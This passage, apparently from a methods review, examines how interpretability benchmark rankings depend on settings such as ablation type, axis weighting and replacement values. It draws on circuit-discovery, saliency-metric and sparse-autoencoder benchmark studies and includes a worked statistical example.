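Mueller and colleagues have a good reply to the charge of favouring one method: the counterfactual defines the task. As in the defence of integrated gradients, the comparison is part of the question, so a component with the same output on both prompts does not belong in the circuit. On this view, a search that replaces outputs with averages does badly because it makes a different comparison. Results from the compiled networks support this view, since the search methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly when they used the same ablation that defined it.

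The reply justifies MIB's scores as measures of how well a method finds the circuit for a given pair of prompts. It doesn't show that a CMD of 0.03 is evidence that paired prompts find the components GPT-2 needs for name completion in general, including those that recognise that a name should come next. Mueller and colleagues would need to rescore the same two sets of circuits with mean ablation to find out how much of the gap comes from using the same replacement method in the search and the scoring. If the circuits found with averages then scored better, the lead of paired prompts on GPT-2 would reflect the choice of what to measure more than the quality of the search.

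## How to tell whether a conclusion depends on the settings

A conclusion is robust if it holds under every setting in a stated set of defensible ones. A setting is defensible if it suits the question and the researcher could justify it without knowing which method it favours. For example, zero ablation isn't defensible for a researcher who only wants to know how a model uses information that varies between prompts, because it also removes the constant part of each component's output.

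Researchers have to state the set of settings over which they claim a ranking holds, because nearly any ranking changes over a wide enough set. For example, no ranking of two crossing curves holds under every weighting. They should also list the settings before they compute any scores. Otherwise they can pick the ones that favour a particular method, as Wickstrøm and colleagues did on purpose.

### A worked example

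Suppose researchers score three circuit-finding methods, A, B and C, on the same 200 prompts, with higher scores being better. They consider two axes defensible (a linear one and a logarithmic one that starts at 0.1% of the network) and two replacement values (mean and resample). Testing all four combinations shows which of the two choices is responsible for a change in the results.

| Setting | A | B | C | Order |
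|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Linear axis, mean ablation | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.60 | A, B, C |
| 2. Logarithmic axis, mean ablation | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.40 | B, A, C |
| 3. Linear axis, resample ablation | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.52 | A, B, C |
| 4. Logarithmic axis, resample ablation | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.57 | B, C, A |

Before computing these scores, the researchers should plot the curves for each replacement value and look for crossings. If two methods' curves don't cross, the researchers don't need to compare them on further axes.

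Sometimes you can tell from the scores that two curves cross, even if the curves are unpublished. Under resample ablation, B leads C by 0.21 on the linear axis and by 0.01 on the logarithmic one. From 0.1% upwards, every size has at least 1/ln(1000), or 0.145, times as much weight on the logarithmic axis as on the linear one. If B's curve were never below C's, B's lead on the logarithmic axis would be at least 0.145 × 0.21, or 0.03. The actual lead is only 0.01, so the curves must cross, and another weighting could put C ahead of B.

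The next step is to measure how much the order changes. Spearman's rank correlation between two orders of n methods is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. With three methods, this is 1 − Σd²/4. Between settings 1 and 4, A drops two places while B and C each rise one, so Σd² is 6 and ρ is −0.5.

| | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
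| Setting 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Setting 2 | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Setting 3 | | | −0.5 |

The average correlation is 0.25. The winner differs in four of the six pairs of settings, and the axis also differs in all four. Changing only the replacement value never changes the winner.

Researchers should report both the rank correlation and any change of winner, because the correlation can stay high when the winner changes. If only the top two of twelve methods swap places, ρ is still 0.993. The share of settings in which a method wins isn't the probability that it is best. For example, adding a third axis similar to the linear one would give A more wins without adding new information.

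Some of these changes may be sampling noise. Suppose resampling the prompts gives a standard error of 0.02 for the difference between methods A and B in any one setting. If A leads by 0.06 in setting 1 and trails by 0.06 in setting 2, both gaps are three standard errors from zero. A lead of only 0.01 in setting 3 could easily be noise.

The results still don't show that resample ablation removes A's lead. Researchers should test the change in the lead, which is 0.05 between settings 1 and 3. If the errors in the two settings are independent, the standard error of the change is 0.02 × √2, or 0.028, so the change is less than two standard errors. Between settings 1 and 2, the lead changes by 0.12, more than four standard errors. The errors are usually correlated because both settings use the same prompts, so researchers should compute the change on each resample.

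The researchers can therefore conclude that B does better than C in three settings and about equally well in the fourth, and that the choice between A and B depends on the axis. They can't conclude that A is the best method, although they would have if they had used only setting 1.

Resampling prompts misses some kinds of error. For attributions, Sarpong and Commey propose first checking that two methods explain the same output over the same features, then comparing their references and what each treats as an absent feature. The next step is to measure each method's approximation error against a run with more steps or samples. A researcher should report that the methods disagree only if these checks reveal no difference.

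### Rankings that change from image to image

Researchers have also tested the metrics themselves. An early paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), ranked attribution methods separately on each image and measured how well the rankings agreed. It used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and compared four attribution methods with an edge detector, which ignores the network. Its main metric is a deletion test that removes at most 100 pixels, one at a time, and averages the drop in the classifier's confidence.

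To measure agreement they used Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o/D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. People who use this statistic often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, with removed pixels set to the dataset's mean colour. With random colours, the same test gave 0.22. Leaving out the edge detector, which ranked more consistently than the real methods, lowered these figures to 0.37 and 0.13.

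These values are less bad than they sound, because α can be low even when one method ranks first on most images. With two methods and many images, α equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which the better method ranks first. If that share is 85%, α is 0.49, and reaching 0.65 takes about 90%. A low α means that the metric can't be used to predict reliably which method will do best on the next image. The average ranking can still be reliable, and different methods may really be best on different images.

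The averages over 10,000 images were very precise, but they depended on the replacement colour. Gradient times input ranked first with the mean colour and SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values, ranked first with random colours, so more images would not have settled which method was better.

Removing the least important pixels first favoured the edge detector, a clear sign that this version of the metric measured something other than what the network used. Tomsett and colleagues explain that edge detection gives low importance to large areas of one colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information. They tested one network on one task and present the results as a demonstration that metrics can be unreliable, not as a general verdict.

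*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) uses the same statistic and proposes training the classifier differently so that rankings are more consistent. This may make the benchmark more reliable, but its results would apply to networks trained that way.

### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders represent a model's activations with a few features out of thousands, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. Nobody knows which features a language model uses, so researchers compare autoencoders with indirect metrics, most of them collected in the SAEBench suite. Chanin (2026) examined six of these metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

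Two of them, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), switch off N features. SCR starts with a classifier trained on biased data, in which, for example, all the doctors are men. It switches off the N features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. TPP trains one classifier per class, such as each profession, and switches off the N features that matter most to one classifier. It then measures how much more that classifier's accuracy drops than the others'.

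Sparse probing predicts a property of the text from only k features. SAEBench has an original version of this test with 5 datasets and a newer one with 113. RAVEL tests whether changing features can alter one fact about an entity without changing others. In automated interpretation, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict when the feature will be active.

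Chanin ran each metric five times on one autoencoder with different random seeds, then tested whether the metrics could distinguish four similar designs, each trained from three seeds. A third test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features to calculate the true quality of 35 autoencoders, meaning how closely their learned features matched the true ones.

| Metric | Variation between reruns | Four similar designs | Rank correlation with true quality |
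|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 3% to 39% | each seed gives a different winner | −0.03 at N = 10, 0.60 at N = 500 |
| SCR | 3% to 6% | each seed gives a different winner | 0.65 at N = 10, −0.64 at N = 500 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | 0.3% to 1.2% | each seed gives a different winner at k = 1 | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.2% | small but detectable differences at k = 1 and 5 | not tested separately |
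| RAVEL | 0.2% to 2.8% | detectable differences on one of its scores | not possible |
| Automated interpretation | 0.5% | no clear differences | not possible |

TPP and SCR did worst. When N was 500, both scores fell as training continued, which would imply that training makes an autoencoder worse. At the standard N of 10, SCR fell during training for two of four autoencoders. It also gave 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders a higher score than a perfect one built from the true features. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

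Averaging SCR over N would make it threshold-free but would not fix it, because the average would combine scores that rise with true quality and scores that fall with it. The best N can also differ between tests. On the artificial data, TPP tracks quality best at N = 500, but on the real model, N = 500 is the setting at which its score falls during training.

Two single runs should differ by at least about 3.9s before the difference is treated as meaningful, where s is the standard deviation between reruns. For TPP at N = 50, this threshold is 0.083, while the average score is only 0.094. For the larger sparse-probing suite, it is 0.004 to 0.008, depending on k.

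A small rerun error doesn't show that the top-scoring design is reliably better, because training another copy of the same design can change the score much more. Agreement between metrics also depends on how similar the autoencoders being compared are. The average rank correlation between the more informative metrics was 0.44 for four very different autoencoders and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Most new designs are small modifications of old ones, so 0.08 is the more relevant figure for everyday comparisons.

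The evidence against SCR and TPP is strong because it comes from several independent tests. The evidence for sparse probing is weaker because the correlation between sparse probing and true quality comes from artificial data, and the tests of real autoencoders during training all used a single language model.

### A network with hand-set weights

Artificial data alone may not reveal whether an attribution is right, because a trained network may ignore features its designers intended it to use. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a network that reached 100% accuracy on a designed task using only objects near the edge of the image, although the designers had also put relevant objects in the centre. The researchers therefore set a network's weights by hand.

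Their main network reports which of several target colours covers the most pixels. Its first part contains a detector for each colour. For a target (R, G, B) and a pixel (r, g, b), the detector computes

ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2),

where each I is 1 if the value matches exactly and 0 for any other whole number, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A full match gives 3 − 2 = 1, and a pixel that matches on only two values gives 0. The next part counts the matches, and the counts become the logits. Every pixel of a target colour therefore matters equally, and the background doesn't matter at all.

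When the relevant pixels are known, a reference input can be tested by checking whether the attributions match them. Integrated gradients passed a test that required an overlap score of 0.5 with the relevant pixels when the reference was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), but failed when it was black, (0, 0, 0). The two colours look almost the same, but with black as the reference, the background pixels no longer equal their reference values and can receive credit. Occlusion also passed only with the true background colour.

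Zhang and colleagues then tested evaluation metrics on two versions of the network. One ignores any colour that is neither a target nor the background. In the other, such colours activate extra channels with random connections to the counting part, imitating the unpredictable way a trained network may respond to unfamiliar images. The table shows how closely each metric's ranking of attribution methods matched the ranking from the known answer. Sensitivity-N compares the total attribution of groups of pixels with the effect of removing them.

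| Response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

All three metrics became less accurate when replacement pixels could cause unpredictable responses, and insertion became useless. This supports the out-of-distribution objection, since the two versions differ only in how the network treats unfamiliar colours. It also shows that a metric with stable rankings isn't necessarily accurate, since insertion gave the steadier rankings in the tests by Picard and colleagues.

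Unfamiliar colours don't explain the whole gap, because insertion reached only 0.42 without them. Part of the rest may come from the comparison itself, since insertion depends only on the order of the pixels, while the overlap score also depends on the size of their attributions. Two methods that order the pixels identically would get the same insertion score but could get different overlap scores.

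Results from this network may not transfer to trained ones. For a target colour of (255, 127, 0), the detector responds only in the last half percent of the straight path from the background. In the trained networks that Miglani and colleagues measured, the output changed mostly in the first half of the path. A method could therefore fail on one network because of a feature that the other lacks. Random connections are also only one way to imitate how networks respond to strange images.

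Zhang and colleagues accept part of this limit. They take a failure as proof that a method doesn't always work on networks of that kind, but they don't take a pass as proof that it does. That is sound, but a user who cares about one trained network needs evidence about that network. InterpBench's networks are closer to ordinary models because their weights come from training, though its designers still choose the circuit. In general, the more natural a test network is, the harder it is to be sure of the right answer.

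### Four remedies and their costs

One remedy is for everyone to use the same settings. A fixed standard makes results from different papers comparable and stops researchers from choosing settings after they have seen the scores. However, the standard itself can favor some methods over others. If the field adopted setting 1 from the worked example, A would be the best method by definition, and people would design new methods to do well on large circuits. A standard setting can also measure quality poorly. In SAEBench, the standard N of 10 gave TPP scores that were almost unrelated to true quality. Correcting a standard then makes new results incomparable with old ones.

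Researchers can instead report a panel of several scores. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitKIT, software that tests a circuit in six ways. It measures faithfulness twice, first with replacement values from a paired prompt and then with zeros or averages. It also checks whether other samples of data give the same circuit, whether the result holds under rewording, whether the circuit outperforms others of equal size, and whether it works on a related task.

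The panel shows disagreements that a single score would hide. On name completion with GPT-2 Small, three related methods had a perfect faithfulness of 1.00 when the replacement values came from paired prompts, but scored 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22 when the replacement values were zeros. Across all six methods in that test, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.21. The contrast was even larger for a circuit for refusing harmful requests, which recovered 85% of the behaviour with paired prompts but had a faithfulness of −2.61 with zeros. The negative score means that the isolated circuit favoured complying.

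Reporting a panel of scores lets researchers select the favourable one. If two equally good methods are compared on six unrelated scores, each has a 98% chance of winning at least one. Researchers can limit this by naming a main score in advance and always publishing the rest. The scores in a panel can also all share one hidden setting. Seth and colleagues evaluate most circuits at a single size, which in Llama-3.2 1B keeps 371 of 528 components, so their panel varies the ablation but reintroduces a fixed cutoff.

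A reporting checklist requires authors to state their settings but doesn't restrict which ones they choose. Besides the items already mentioned, Sarpong and Commey's checklist includes the exact output being explained, how features are grouped, any random seeds, the results of basic sanity checks, and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability. Reporting these takes little space. Their example for integrated gradients fits in a short paragraph, including a blurred reference and 200 steps checked against 2,000.

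That example also shows what a checklist can miss. It gives an insertion area of 0.74 without stating what the insertion test started from or how many pixels each step restored. The blurred reference is listed for the attribution method, and readers can't assume that the test used it too. A checklist for threshold-free scores would also need the axis, the cutoffs sampled, the replacement value and the output measured. Even a complete checklist records only the settings used, so readers would still have to recompute the scores to learn whether another setting changes the conclusion. Sarpong and Commey offer their checklist as a proposal, and no community has adopted it as a standard.

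The remaining remedy is to choose the weighting and other settings for a particular use, such as giving more weight to small sizes for reading a circuit or to large ones for removing unneeded components. Of the four remedies, only this one provides a reason for the ranking. Its drawback is that people with different uses get different rankings, and many researchers release methods without knowing how others will use them. A researcher can also invent a use that justifies the settings after seeing which method wins.

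A plausible link between a score and a use may also be wrong. Seth and colleagues used each of ten scoring methods to choose which 30% of Llama-3.2 3B to remove, then measured how well the model answered yes-or-no questions. Faithfulness with paired prompts had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the accuracy retained, so methods that scored as more faithful tended to be worse guides for pruning. When they instead stored parts of the model at lower numerical precision, faithfulness under ablation predicted the accuracy retained (0.73), but faithfulness with paired prompts did not reliably predict it (0.23).

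The pruning figure is the most extreme result in a larger set, the sign of the correlation changes between tasks, and each combination used only one random seed. The results are therefore too weak to show that faithful circuits are generally bad for pruning, though they are good evidence against assuming that a faithfulness score predicts success. When researchers can test a use directly, as with pruning, the result of that test, such as the pruned model's accuracy, is better evidence than any weighting of the faithfulness curve.
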